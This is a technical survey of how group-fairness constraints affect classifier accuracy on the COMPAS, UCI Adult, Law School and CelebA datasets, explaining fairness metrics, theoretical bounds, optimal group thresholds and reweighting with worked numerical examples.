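# Accuracy and Group Fairness in Classifiers Trained on COMPAS, UCI Adult, Law School and CelebA

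## The four datasets and how accuracy and fairness are measured on them

A classifier is a program that learns from past examples to sort cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to judge loan applications, and some US courts use them to estimate which defendants will offend again. A classifier often makes more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, about one demographic group than about another, and researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for training classifiers that treat groups more equally. These methods often change the classifier's accuracy too, by an amount that depends heavily on the data and on how researchers define "accurate" and "equal".

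Much of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted how many of 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 used each dataset. UCI Adult, which contains census records with each person's income, appeared in 118 articles. COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and their later arrests, appeared in 81. Law School (students and their bar exam results) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities) ranked sixth and seventh, with 17 and 16 articles.

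### Classifiers, scores and test sets

A binary classifier gives one of two answers. On UCI Adult, it predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the answer 1, or "positive", means yes. A positive answer can be unfavorable, as on COMPAS, where it usually means that police will arrest the defendant again.

Most classifiers get to the answer in two steps. They first compute a score from what the data says about the person, usually a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the likelihood of a positive label. They then compare the score with a fixed cut-off, the decision threshold. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, write the rule like this:

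Ŷ = 1 if f(x, s) ≥ τ, and otherwise Ŷ = 0

Let x be the person's ordinary features, such as age and education, and s the sensitive attribute that defines the groups, such as sex or race. The score is f(x, s), the threshold is τ, the prediction is Ŷ, and the label in the dataset is Y. Someone with a score of 0.62 gets a positive prediction at τ = 0.5 and a negative one at τ = 0.7.

The program learns its scoring rule from a training set of labelled records. Researchers then measure its performance on a test set of records they have held back, since a program can do very well on its training records just by memorising them. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, train on 80% of the records and test on the other 20%. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, use a 70/30 split. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing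 Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, also set aside a validation set for choosing between candidate models before the final test. Researchers usually compare results with those of a baseline classifier, which is trained only to minimise average error, without considering groups.

### What the datasets contain

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose recorded label is positive. Across the four datasets, the gap between the two groups' base rates ranges from about 13 percentage points on COMPAS to about 40 on CelebA.

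| Dataset | Records | Positive label | Usual groups | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 48,842 (45,222 without missing values) | Income above $50,000 | Men / women | 31.2% / 11.4% |
| COMPAS | 7,214 (6,172 after cleaning) | Re-arrest within two years | Black / white defendants | 52.3% / 39.1% |
| Law School | 20,798 | Passes the bar exam | White / non-white students | 92.1% / 72.3% |
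| CelebA | 202,599 images | "Attractive" | Women / men | about 65% / about 25% |

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted UCI Adult from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey and donated it to a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, in 1996. About 7% of the records have missing values. Many researchers drop those records, others keep them, and Le Quy and colleagues note that some do not say what they did. The usual sensitive attribute is sex, though some papers use race or age. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) reports that 9,539 of the 30,527 men and 1,669 of the 14,695 women in the cleaned dataset earn more than $50,000. High-earning women are 3.7% of these records, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 3.7 percentage points.

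The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the dataset to audit the tool for racial bias and released it in 2016. It covers defendants the tool scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and includes their criminal history, age, sex and race. The label records whether police arrested the defendant again within two years, which is not quite the same as whether the defendant committed another crime.

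The base rate for white defendants in COMPAS is 822 re-arrests out of 2,103, or 39%. *A Canonical Data Transformation* lists 822 white defendants without a re-arrest and 1,281 with one, which would make the rate 61%, higher than the rate for Black defendants. Those two counts must be swapped, because Le Quy and colleagues report that, of the Black and white defendants in their data, 15.5% are white with a re-arrest and 24.3% are white without one.

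The Law School data comes from a survey that the Law School Admission Council conducted at 163 American law schools in 1991. It includes each student's admission test score, undergraduate grades, law school grades, family income, race and sex. The label is whether the student passed the bar exam, which Le Quy and colleagues' variable list defines as passing on the first try. *Reranking individuals* (2024) reports an overall base rate, the share of students who passed, of 88.97%.

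CelebA is the only one of the four datasets made of images. According to *Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018), it contains 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as baldness or glasses. Fifty paid participants in mainland China, aged 20 to 30, did the labelling. Fairness researchers usually predict the attribute "attractive" and compare women with men. Sattigeri and colleagues concede that this label has shortcomings, but chose it because it was the only one of the 40 that seemed to be a human judgement of quality.

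The CelebA base rates in the table are calculated from that paper's error rates. Its ordinary classifier misclassified 12.13% of the women labelled attractive, 40.43% of the other women, and 21.96% of all women. The overall error rate is the average of the other two, weighted by the share of women in each category. If p is the base rate for women, then 0.2196 = 0.1213p + 0.4043(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.65. The same calculation for men gives about 0.25. These are estimates from one test set, so the base rates in the full dataset may differ by a few percentage points.

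### Different data under the same name

Papers that report accuracy on "Law School" may use different records, prediction targets or protected groups. This problem is worse for Law School than for the other three datasets. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) uses the name for more than 100,000 applications from the 2005 to 2007 admission cycles and predicts who gets in. *AIM* (2024), which uses data from 25 schools, and *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) also predict admission. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) uses the familiar 20,798 records but compares men with women instead of white with non-white students. An accuracy of 90% is barely better than always predicting a pass when 89% of students pass the bar, but it could be impressive for predicting admission.

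Papers that use COMPAS preprocess it in different ways. Fabris and colleagues point out that the only standard preprocessing is ProPublica's, which they consider insufficient, and that this makes methods hard to compare. Many papers keep only Black and white defendants. After ProPublica's cleaning, that leaves 5,278 people, the number in *Reranking individuals*. Chai and colleagues apply the same restriction but have 6,150, so they must have kept several hundred records that the cleaning removes. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification* compares white defendants with everyone else. *AIM* describes the target as the tool's risk score, which would mean the classifier learns to imitate the tool.

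Accuracy on CelebA depends on which of the 40 attributes a paper predicts. Sattigeri and colleagues get 79.8% on "attractive" with ordinary training. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 92.8% for its baseline classifier. Wang and colleagues describe their CelebA labels as remarkably imbalanced, whereas "attractive" splits the images almost evenly, so they were almost certainly predicting a different attribute. Better networks might also explain part of the difference in accuracy.

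Papers describe UCI Adult more consistently than the other three datasets, but their figures still differ. Chai and colleagues give its size as 65,123, which is 16,281 more than every other paper reports. The dataset's test file has 16,281 records, so they may have counted it twice.

### Measuring accuracy

To define all the measures, suppose a lender tests a classifier that predicts who will repay a loan, using 300 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Each applicant falls into one of four cells. A true positive (TP) is an applicant the classifier approved who repaid, and a false negative (FN) is one it rejected who would have repaid. A false positive (FP) is one it approved who defaulted, and a true negative (TN) is one it rejected who would have defaulted.

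| | People | TP | FN | FP | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 120 | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| Group B | 100 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 76 |
| Both | 400 | 130 | 40 | 34 | 196 |

The base rate is 50% in group A (150 of 300) and 20% in group B (20 of 100).

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that match the label:

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = (130 + 196) / 400 = 81.5%

Chai and colleagues write overall accuracy as a weighted sum of each group's true-positive rate (the share of positive cases the classifier gets right) and true-negative rate (the share of negative cases it gets right). Each rate is weighted by the fraction of the whole dataset it covers. In the lender's table, that is 0.375 × 0.80 + 0.375 × 0.80 for group A, plus 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.95 for group B, which again makes 0.815. Good borrowers in group B make up only 5% of the dataset, so finding all of them instead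 of half would raise overall accuracy by only 2.5 points. High-earning women make up 3.7% of UCI Adult, so a classifier that missed all of them would lose at most 3.7 points of accuracy.

Accuracy also makes classifiers look better than they are when one outcome is much more common than the other. Le Quy and colleagues ran logistic regression, a simple standard model that adds up weighted features, on the three tabular datasets. On Law School its accuracy was 90.72%, less than two percentage points higher than predicting that everyone passes. On UCI Adult its accuracy was 78.64%, compared with 75.2% for predicting that nobody earns above $50,000, and it identified fewer than a third of the people who do.

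For this reason some papers use the F1-score, which leaves out the true negatives:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 260 / (260 + 34 + 40) = 77.8%

A classifier that never predicts a positive has an F1-score of zero, however accurate it is. The UCI Adult baseline in Wang and colleagues, for example, has an accuracy of 84.67% but an F1-score of 75.02%. A few papers instead report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC does not depend on a threshold.

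### Measuring the gap between groups

A group gap is any measured difference between groups in a classifier's decisions or errors, and a smaller gap counts as fairer. The simplest is the demographic parity gap, which some papers call statistical parity. It compares how often each group gets a positive prediction, whatever the true labels are:

Demographic parity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)|

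The vertical bar inside the brackets means "given that", and the outer bars remove the sign of the difference. The lender approves 150 of 300 applicants in group A and 14 of 100 in group B, so the gap is 50% − 14% = 36 percentage points. Le Quy and colleagues keep the sign. Their logistic regression on COMPAS has a value of −0.34 because it predicts re-arrest for Black defendants 34 percentage points more often than for white ones.

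An obvious complaint is that this measure ignores who would actually repay. The equal opportunity gap looks only at people with a positive label. In the form that Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, give, it is the difference in true-positive rates:

Equal opportunity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B)|

The true-positive rate is TP / (TP + FN). It is 120/150 = 80% in group A and 10/20 = 50% in group B, a gap of 30 points. A good borrower from group B is therefore much more likely to be rejected than one from group A.

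The accuracy gap and worst-group accuracy use no new ingredients. Compute the accuracy of each group separately, and call it u:

Accuracy gap = highest u − lowest u

Worst-group accuracy = lowest u

Group A's accuracy is (120 + 120)/300 = 80% and group B's is (10 + 76)/100 = 86%, so the accuracy gap is 6 points and the worst-group accuracy is 80%. The classifier therefore serves group A worse by accuracy but group B worse by equal opportunity. Group B's accuracy is high because four-fifths of its members would default and the classifier rejects nearly all of them. A lender trying to raise worst-group accuracy would work on group A and could leave the approval rate unchanged for the members of group B who would repay.

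The accuracy gap depends on how finely researchers divide the groups. Wang and colleagues divide people by both sex and race (by sex and youth on CelebA), and their UCI Adult baseline has a gap of 16.13 points between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. A paper that divides by sex alone should expect a smaller gap, because the accuracy of a merged group is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts. For a given classifier, dividing the groups further can widen the gap but never narrow it. The gap also depends on the utility measure. On CelebA, their baseline has a gap of 3.64 points in accuracy and 19.39 points in F1-score.

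The F1-score and the equal opportunity gap also depend on which label a paper calls positive. On COMPAS, most papers choose re-arrest, but *Reranking individuals* chooses "low risk". If the lender made default the positive label without changing any predictions, accuracy and the demographic parity gap would stay the same. The F1-score would rise from 77.8% to 84.1%, and the equal opportunity gap would fall from 30 points to 15, because it would now compare how often the classifier correctly identifies defaulters in each group.

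### Three formulas for the equalized odds gap

Equalized odds requires the two groups to have the same true-positive rate, as equal opportunity does, and also the same false-positive rate. The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of negative cases that wrongly get a positive prediction. In the lender's table it is 30/150 = 20% for group A and 4/80 = 5% for group B.

That leaves two differences, 30 points and 15 points, which papers combine into one number in different ways. ΔTPR and ΔFPR denote the sizes of the two differences.

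Chai and colleagues add them up, as do Le Quy and colleagues:

ΔTPR + ΔFPR = 30 + 15 = 45 points

Dehdashtian and colleagues take half of the sum:

½ (ΔTPR + ΔFPR) = 22.5 points

Benítez-Peña and colleagues also use the half-sum but print it without the absolute-value signs, presumably by mistake. As printed, the formula would let two differences in opposite directions cancel out.

Cruz and Hardt take whichever difference is larger, over every pair of groups:

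max(ΔTPR, ΔFPR) = 30 points

So the same classifier has an equalized odds gap of 45 points as a sum, 22.5 as a half-sum, or 30 as the larger difference. The sum is twice the half-sum, but the larger difference can't be calculated from either one alone. A half-sum of 10 points could be anything from 10 to 20 points under Cruz and Hardt's formula, which uses the larger difference, depending on how evenly the two differences contribute.

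The formulas can also disagree about which of two results is worse. Le Quy and colleagues publish the separate rates for their logistic regression, which makes it possible to work out all three versions on real data (in percentage points):

| | ΔTPR | ΔFPR | Sum | Half-sum | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's table | 30 | 15 | 45 | 22.5 | 30 |
| UCI Adult, by sex | 1.87 | 0.95 | 2.82 | 1.41 | 1.87 |
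| COMPAS, by race | 39.38 | 25.14 | 64.52 | 32.26 | 39.38 |
| Law School, by race | 8.55 | 41.88 | 50.43 | 25.22 | 41.88 |

COMPAS has the biggest gap when the two differences are added together, but Law School has the biggest when only the larger difference is counted. Nearly all of the Law School gap is among students who fail, because the difference in true-positive rates is small. The model correctly predicts failure for 53% of the non-white students who fail and only 11% of the white students who fail. The tiny gap on UCI Adult also deserves some suspicion, because the model misses more than two-thirds of high earners of both sexes.

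There is no strong reason to prefer one formula over the others, but a reader can't meaningfully compare two papers without checking which formula each one uses.

### The trade-off curve

The trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, shows the smallest group gap attainable at each level of accuracy. If one classifier has 84% accuracy and a 10-point gap, and another has 82% accuracy and a 12-point gap, the first is better on both measures, so the second cannot lie on the curve.

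A third classifier with 80% accuracy and a gap of 3 points would be less accurate than the first but fairer, so neither would dominate the other and both could lie on the curve. Cruz and Hardt call such classifiers incomparable. Choosing between them means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, a judgment that can't be made by measurement alone. Nobody knows the true curve for any of the four datasets, and the curves in papers are estimates from a limited set of models and test records.

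## Why a smaller gap between groups can cost accuracy

Whether closing a gap between groups must reduce accuracy depends on which gap it is. A classifier that gets every label right has no equalized odds gap or accuracy gap, but it has a demographic parity gap whenever the groups' base rates differ. Closing that gap would require it to get some labels wrong. Closing the other two can reduce accuracy only because real classifiers make mistakes. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels, so these arguments are much weaker if the labels are biased.

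### Demographic parity and the base-rate bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that a classifier with no demographic parity gap must make a certain number of errors. Their argument goes like this:

Premise 1: The two groups have different base rates.

Premise 2: A classifier with no demographic parity gap gives positive predictions to the same share of each group.

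A classifier's error rate on a group is at least as large as the difference between the share of the group with a positive prediction and the share with a positive label.

Conclusion: With no demographic parity gap, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

Premise 3 holds because the number of positive predictions in a group equals the number of positive labels, plus the false positives, minus the false negatives. If 40% of a group have a positive label but only 30% get a positive prediction, the false negatives must outnumber the false positives by 10% of the group, so at least 10% of the group's predictions are wrong.

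In symbols, let b be a group's base rate, e its error rate, and r the share of positive predictions, which is the same in both groups:

e_A ≥ |r − b_A| and e_B ≥ |r − b_B|

e_A + e_B ≥ |r − b_A| + |r − b_B| ≥ |b_A − b_B|

The last step holds because r cannot be close to two numbers that are far apart. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so the bound applies to every training method.

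Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and the base rates of positive labels are 40% in A and 20% in B. A perfect predictor makes 400 positive predictions in A and 200 in B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Closing the gap means rejecting 200 people in A who have a positive label, accepting 200 people in B who have a negative one, or changing 100 decisions in each group. Each option makes 200 of the 2,000 decisions wrong, so accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. The error rates are 20% and 0% if all the changes are in one group, or 10% in each if they are split equally. In both cases they add up to 20 points, the difference in base rates.

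The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size, but overall accuracy depends on group size. If group B had only 200 people, changing a perfect predictor to wrongly accept 40 of them could close the gap. The error rates would still add up to 20 points, but 40 errors among 1,200 people in total would lower accuracy by only 3.3 points. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall error can stay small even when the smaller group has a high error rate.

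They also give a version for gaps that are not zero:

e_A + e_B ≥ (difference in base rates) − (demographic parity gap)

In the example with equal groups, a classifier that keeps a gap of 5 points must have error rates that add up to at least 15 points.

### The bound on the four datasets

The bound is much less informative for real classifiers, because they are far from perfect. Zhao and Gordon trained an ordinary neural network on UCI Adult, where they report base rates of 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so the bound is 19.7 points. The network's error rates added up to 27.5 points and differed by 11.5, which works out to 19.5% for men and 8.0% for women. A classifier with no demographic parity gap could have the same error rates without violating the bound, so the bound alone predicts no loss of accuracy on UCI Adult.

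When Zhao and Gordon penalised the network for internal features that revealed a person's sex, the gap shrank from 18.9 points to 3.2 and the overall error rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. Their results are consistent with the theory, as they say, but they would also have been consistent with it if the error had not risen.

The same comparison is possible for the other datasets, using the base rates given earlier and published results for ordinary classifiers:

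| Dataset | Bound (points) | Sum of the two error rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 19.7 | 27.5 |
| COMPAS | 13.2 | about 69 |
| Law School | 19.8 | at least 26 |
| CelebA | about 40 | about 35 |

The COMPAS and CelebA figures are calculated from Chai and colleagues' baseline classifiers, which are 65.58% and 82.67% accurate, assuming that errors are about equally common in both groups. The Law School figure comes from Le Quy and colleagues' logistic regression. It wrongly predicts a pass for about 13% of all non-white students and 7% of all white students, and its lower true-positive rate for non-white students adds at least 6 percentage points.

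CelebA is the only one of the four datasets where the bound implies a loss of accuracy. The sum would have to rise by about 5 points, which would lower overall accuracy by two or three points. This figure is very rough because the CelebA base rates are estimates.

### The most accurate classifier for a given gap

A classifier's probabilities help explain why accuracy falls on UCI Adult. Suppose a classifier has the true probability η that each person's label is positive, given everything in the data. The most accurate rule is then to predict the more likely label, which means using a cut-off of one half for everyone. Statisticians call this rule the Bayes-optimal classifier. It still makes mistakes, because someone with a 70% chance of a positive label has a 30% chance of a negative one.

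Limiting the demographic parity gap changes the cut-offs. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proved this for decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. Its objective is the number of violent crimes prevented minus a fixed penalty for each detention, which is equivalent to accuracy if the penalty is half a crime. Without a limit on the gap, the best rule uses the same cut-off for everybody. If courts must detain the same share of each racial group, the best rule detains the riskiest people in each group up to that share. Any other rule would release somebody while detaining a less risky member of the same group, and swapping the two would prevent more crime without changing the detention rates. Each group therefore gets its own cut-off. For example, a court might detain Black defendants with a risk of at least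 20% and white defendants with a risk of at least 10%.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues see a moral drawback to separate cut-offs as well as a practical one. A single cut-off holds everyone to the same standard regardless of race, which is one understanding of equality, and separate cut-offs give that up.

How far each group's cut-off should move depends partly on how many errors the changed predictions add. Suppose a person in group A, the group with more positive predictions, has probability η of having a positive true label. A positive prediction for this person is wrong with probability 1 − η, and a negative one is wrong with probability η, so changing the prediction from positive to negative adds 2η − 1 expected errors. This is 0.04 at η = 0.52 and 0.90 at η = 0.95.

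The change also lowers group A's share of positive predictions, by more if the group is small. If p_A is the share of the whole dataset that belongs to group A, closing the gap by one point in this way costs p_A(2η − 1) points of accuracy. The cheapest way to reach a given gap is to keep changing whichever predictions cost the least per point, in either group, until the next change would cost the same in both. Call that cost t. Solving for η gives the two cut-offs:

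Cut-off for group A = 1/2 + t / (2p_A)

Cut-off for group B = 1/2 − t / (2p_B)

*Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) and *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* both contain this formula. One corollary in the second paper omits the 2 in the denominator, which must be a slip, since the general formula behind the corollary includes the 2.

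Men make up 67.3% of Zhao and Gordon's UCI Adult records. At t = 0.1, where closing the gap by one more point lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point, the cut-off for men rises to 0.57 and the cut-off for women falls to 0.35. The women's cut-off moves about twice as far because there are about half as many women, so changing the decision for one woman closes more of the gap than changing it for one man.

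Some classifiers are not allowed to use the sensitive attribute when they make a prediction, often for legal reasons. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out the best rule for this case too. The cut-off then depends on how likely a person is to belong to each group, given the other features. On UCI Adult, records with features typical of men would get a higher cut-off, even when they belong to women. A classifier that knows each person's sex can always ignore it, so this restriction can never improve the trade-off and will usually make it worse.

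Later work covers more kinds of gap and more groups. Yang, Huang and Chang (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, derived the best classifier for several sensitive attributes at once, such as race and sex. If the classifier is allowed to use those attributes, each combination gets its own cut-off.

### Why the first reductions are cheap

The accuracy lost per point, t, starts at zero because the first people whose predictions change are those closest to the cut-off. For a person with a 51% chance of a positive label, predicting a negative instead raises the chance of an error only from 49% to 51%. As the cut-offs move further from one half, each additional change goes against stronger evidence and adds more expected errors.

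Take two groups of 1,000 people again, this time with a starting gap of 40 points. Suppose that each group has 10 people at every percentage point of probability between 30% and 70%. The groups are the same size, so the cut-offs move by equal amounts:

| Cut-offs for A and B | Remaining gap | Predictions changed | Extra errors | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 40 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
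| 0.55 / 0.45 | 30 points | 100 | 5 | 0.25 points |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 20 points | 200 | 20 | 1 point |
| 0.65 / 0.35 | 10 points | 300 | 45 | 2.25 points |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0 | 400 | 80 | 4 points |

Halving the gap lowers accuracy by one point, and removing the rest lowers it by three more. Removing the last 10 points of the gap lowers accuracy seven times as much as removing the first 10.

The exact numbers depend on how many people are near the cut-off, but the pattern does not. Menon and Williamson proved that, for the best possible classifier, each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* extends the result to equal opportunity and several other gaps. Menon and Williamson warn that their proof does not cover fairness measures that divide the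 two groups' rates of positive predictions rather than subtracting them.

"At least as much" allows for a constant loss of accuracy per point of the gap, which is what happens with a perfect predictor. Every probability is then 0 or 1, so every changed prediction adds a full error. In the earlier example with base rates of 40% and 20%, removing each point of the gap lowers accuracy by half a point throughout. Menon and Williamson found the same contrast in two artificial datasets. The trade-off was a straight line when a feature determined the label exactly, and a curve when the probability of a positive label rose gradually with the feature. Early reductions in the gap therefore sacrifice little accuracy only because the labels are hard to predict.

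The loss of accuracy also depends on the features. If they contain little information about group membership, or if the features that predict the label are not the ones that predict the group, the most accurate classifier will already have a small gap. Menon and Williamson derived a formula for the size of that gap. Limiting the gap to any larger value does not reduce accuracy.

This theory assumes that the classifier uses the true probabilities, which no real classifier has. If a baseline classifier's estimates are poor, a training method that happens to improve them could shrink the gap without reducing accuracy. The theory describes the best trade-off the data allows, and a given method on a given network may do better or worse than the theory seems to suggest.

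### Equalized odds and ROC curves

The base-rate argument does not apply to equalized odds, which can lower accuracy only if the classifier's scores are imperfect. A perfect classifier has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0% in both groups, so its gap is zero whatever the base rates are.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is the standard way to picture imperfect scores. It plots the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis as the cut-off for a positive prediction is lowered from a level where nobody gets one to a level where everybody does. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where both rates are 0%, to the top right, where both are 100%. Perfect scores give a curve that passes through the top left corner, and random scores give a diagonal line.

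Each group has its own ROC curve, and each cut-off corresponds to a point on that curve, which gives the group's true positive rate and false positive rate. A classifier has no equalized odds gap only if both rates are the same for both groups.

Equalized odds can reduce accuracy even if the two groups' ROC curves are identical. The lender from the previous section has 300 applicants from group A, with a base rate of 50%, and 100 from group B, with a base rate of 20%. Suppose it can use a loose cut-off, which gives a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in either group, or a strict one, which gives 50% and 5%. The loose cut-off is better for group A, with an accuracy of 80% against 72.5%. The strict cut-off is better for group B, with 86% against 80%, because most of its members would default, so avoiding false positives matters more. Using the better cut-off for each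 group gives an overall accuracy of 81.5%. Equalized odds requires the lender to use the same cut-off for both groups, and the better choice is the loose one, which lowers overall accuracy by 1.5 points to 80%.

Accuracy falls further if the lender's scores are less informative about group B. Suppose that, at the loose cut-off, the lender accepts only 65% of the good borrowers in group B, still with a false-positive rate of 20%. The curves now meet only at the strict cut-off, and using it for both groups gives an accuracy of 75.9%, a loss of 5.6 points. Group B's results are the same as before, so the whole loss comes from rejecting more of the good borrowers in group A.

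If the curves don't meet anywhere useful, the classifier can still match the groups by deciding at random for some people in the better-predicted group. This moves that group below its own curve. Chai and colleagues define the best result with no equalized odds gap as the most accurate point that both groups can reach.

Chai and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds is not inherent, because the curve they estimate for it is almost flat on UCI Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, while their curve for demographic parity falls noticeably. But their method partly guarantees a flat curve. It looks for true-positive and false-positive rates that keep each group's accuracy at or below the best accuracy from ordinary training, without checking whether any ROC curve passes through those rates. For example, with Zhao and Gordon's error rates on UCI Adult, a true-positive rate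 of about 40% and a false-positive rate of about 1.4% for both sexes would leave accuracy unchanged for men and women, but this calculation doesn't show whether any classifier can reach those rates. When Chai and colleagues instead model the scores themselves, assuming that they follow bell curves of equal width, they estimate accuracy losses of 1.3 points on COMPAS, 2.9 on CelebA and 4.4 on UCI Adult.

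Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement than equalized odds because only the true-positive rates have to match, and each group can keep its own false-positive rate. The smallest possible loss of accuracy is therefore never larger than under equalized odds. It can be very small when one group has few positive labels. On UCI Adult, identifying another tenth of the high-earning women means giving positive predictions to only 0.37% of all records, plus any false positives this adds.

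### The accuracy gap

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that a perfect classifier has no accuracy gap between groups. But if one group's labels are harder to predict than the other's, and the classifier already predicts each group as well as the data allows, the only way to close the gap is to make more mistakes about the group that is easier to predict.

Zhao and Gordon's baseline on UCI Adult misclassifies 19.5% of men and 8.0% of women. Raising the women's error rate to 19.5% would close the gap, but it would lower overall accuracy by about 3.8 points without improving predictions for men. Their penalty on features that reveal sex hardly affected the gap, which stayed between 10.6 and 11.6 points at every strength they tried. They attribute the gap to noise in the labels and differences between the best prediction rules for men and women.

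The claim that the classifier is already as good as possible for each group is the weaker of the two. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a network might be less accurate on a small group than it could be. The gap could then shrink without a loss of accuracy. A researcher can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether this is the case.

The best classifier for this kind of gap also uses a separate cut-off for each group. Yang and colleagues believe they are the first to derive this classifier, but *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) had already covered equal accuracy for a single sensitive attribute.

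### Demographic parity and equalized odds together

Chai and colleagues prove that if the base rates differ between groups, a classifier that exactly satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds cannot be more accurate than one that gives everybody the same prediction.

The proof is short. With no equalized odds gap, both groups have the same true-positive rate T and the same false-positive rate F. In a group with base rate b, the share of positive predictions is

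bT + (1 − b)F = F + b(T − F)

Subtracting this share for group B from the share for group A gives the demographic parity gap:

Demographic parity gap = |b_A − b_B| × |T − F|

If the base rates differ, the gap can only be zero when T = F. People with a positive label are then no more likely to get a positive prediction than people with a negative one, so the predictions contain no information about the labels. If b is now the base rate of the whole dataset, the accuracy is

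bT + (1 − b)(1 − T)

This is a straight line in T, so it is highest at one of the ends. At T = 1, everyone gets a positive prediction and the accuracy is b. At T = 0, nobody does and the accuracy is 1 − b.

That would mean an accuracy of about 89% on Law School, 75% on UCI Adult, 53% on COMPAS and roughly 50% on CelebA.

The result is less discouraging if small gaps are acceptable. With no equalized odds gap, the demographic parity gap equals the difference in base rates times T − F, and both factors are small on COMPAS. The base rates differ by 13.2 points, and a classifier with 65% accuracy has a T − F of about 0.3, so its demographic parity gap would be only about 4 points. Chai and colleagues report a similar COMPAS classifier, with an accuracy of 64.7%, a demographic parity gap of 3.3 points and an equalized odds gap of 1.0. On CelebA, the base rates differ by about 40 points and classifiers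 are much more accurate, so the same calculation gives a gap of roughly 25 points.

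## How fairness-aware training changes a classifier

The formulas for the best cut-offs use true probabilities, which a classifier has to estimate from training records. Fairness-aware training changes what the classifier learns from those records. Most methods reweight the records, penalize or limit the gap between groups, or try to remove the sensitive attribute from the classifier's internal features.

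All of these methods need to know each person's group during training but not at decision time. Threshold adjustment does need it at decision time, because it sets a separate cut-off for each group after training. Some researchers still include the sensitive attribute as an ordinary feature. Group labels for training can be hard to find, especially for images. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that image datasets usually lack them, and that most existing labels record how an annotator perceived the person. CelebA's label for sex also records an annotator's perception.

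### Reweighting and resampling the training data

Deleting the column for the sensitive attribute does little to reduce the demographic parity gap. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained a decision tree on UCI Adult with and without each person's sex. The gap was 16.48 percentage points with the sex column and 16.65 without it. Other features contain much of the same information. For example, the relationship column has the values "husband" and "wife".

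Kamiran and Calders instead give each record a weight, chosen so that sex and income are unrelated in the weighted data. The weight for a record in group s with label c is:

W(s, c) = (records in group s × records with label c) / (all records × records with both)

The cleaned UCI Adult dataset has 45,222 records, and 11,208 of them (24.8%) have a high income. If income were unrelated to sex, 24.8% of the 14,695 women, or 3,642, would have one. Only 1,669 do, so each of them gets a weight of 3,642 / 1,669 = 2.18. The other weights follow in the same way:

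| | Records | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women above $50,000 | 1,669 | 3,642 | 2.18 |
| Other women | 13,026 | 11,053 | 0.85 |
| Men above $50,000 | 9,539 | 7,566 | 0.79 |
| Other men | 20,988 | 22,961 | 1.09 |

The program then trains as usual, except that each mistake counts in proportion to the record's weight. Missing a high-earning woman counts as 2.18, and wrongly giving a woman a positive prediction counts as 0.85. A positive prediction for a woman therefore has the lower expected weighted error when her probability of a high income exceeds 0.85 / (0.85 + 2.18) = 28%. For a man, the same calculation gives 58%. Reweighting therefore has much the same effect as separate cut-offs for men and women, as long as the features reveal a person's sex.

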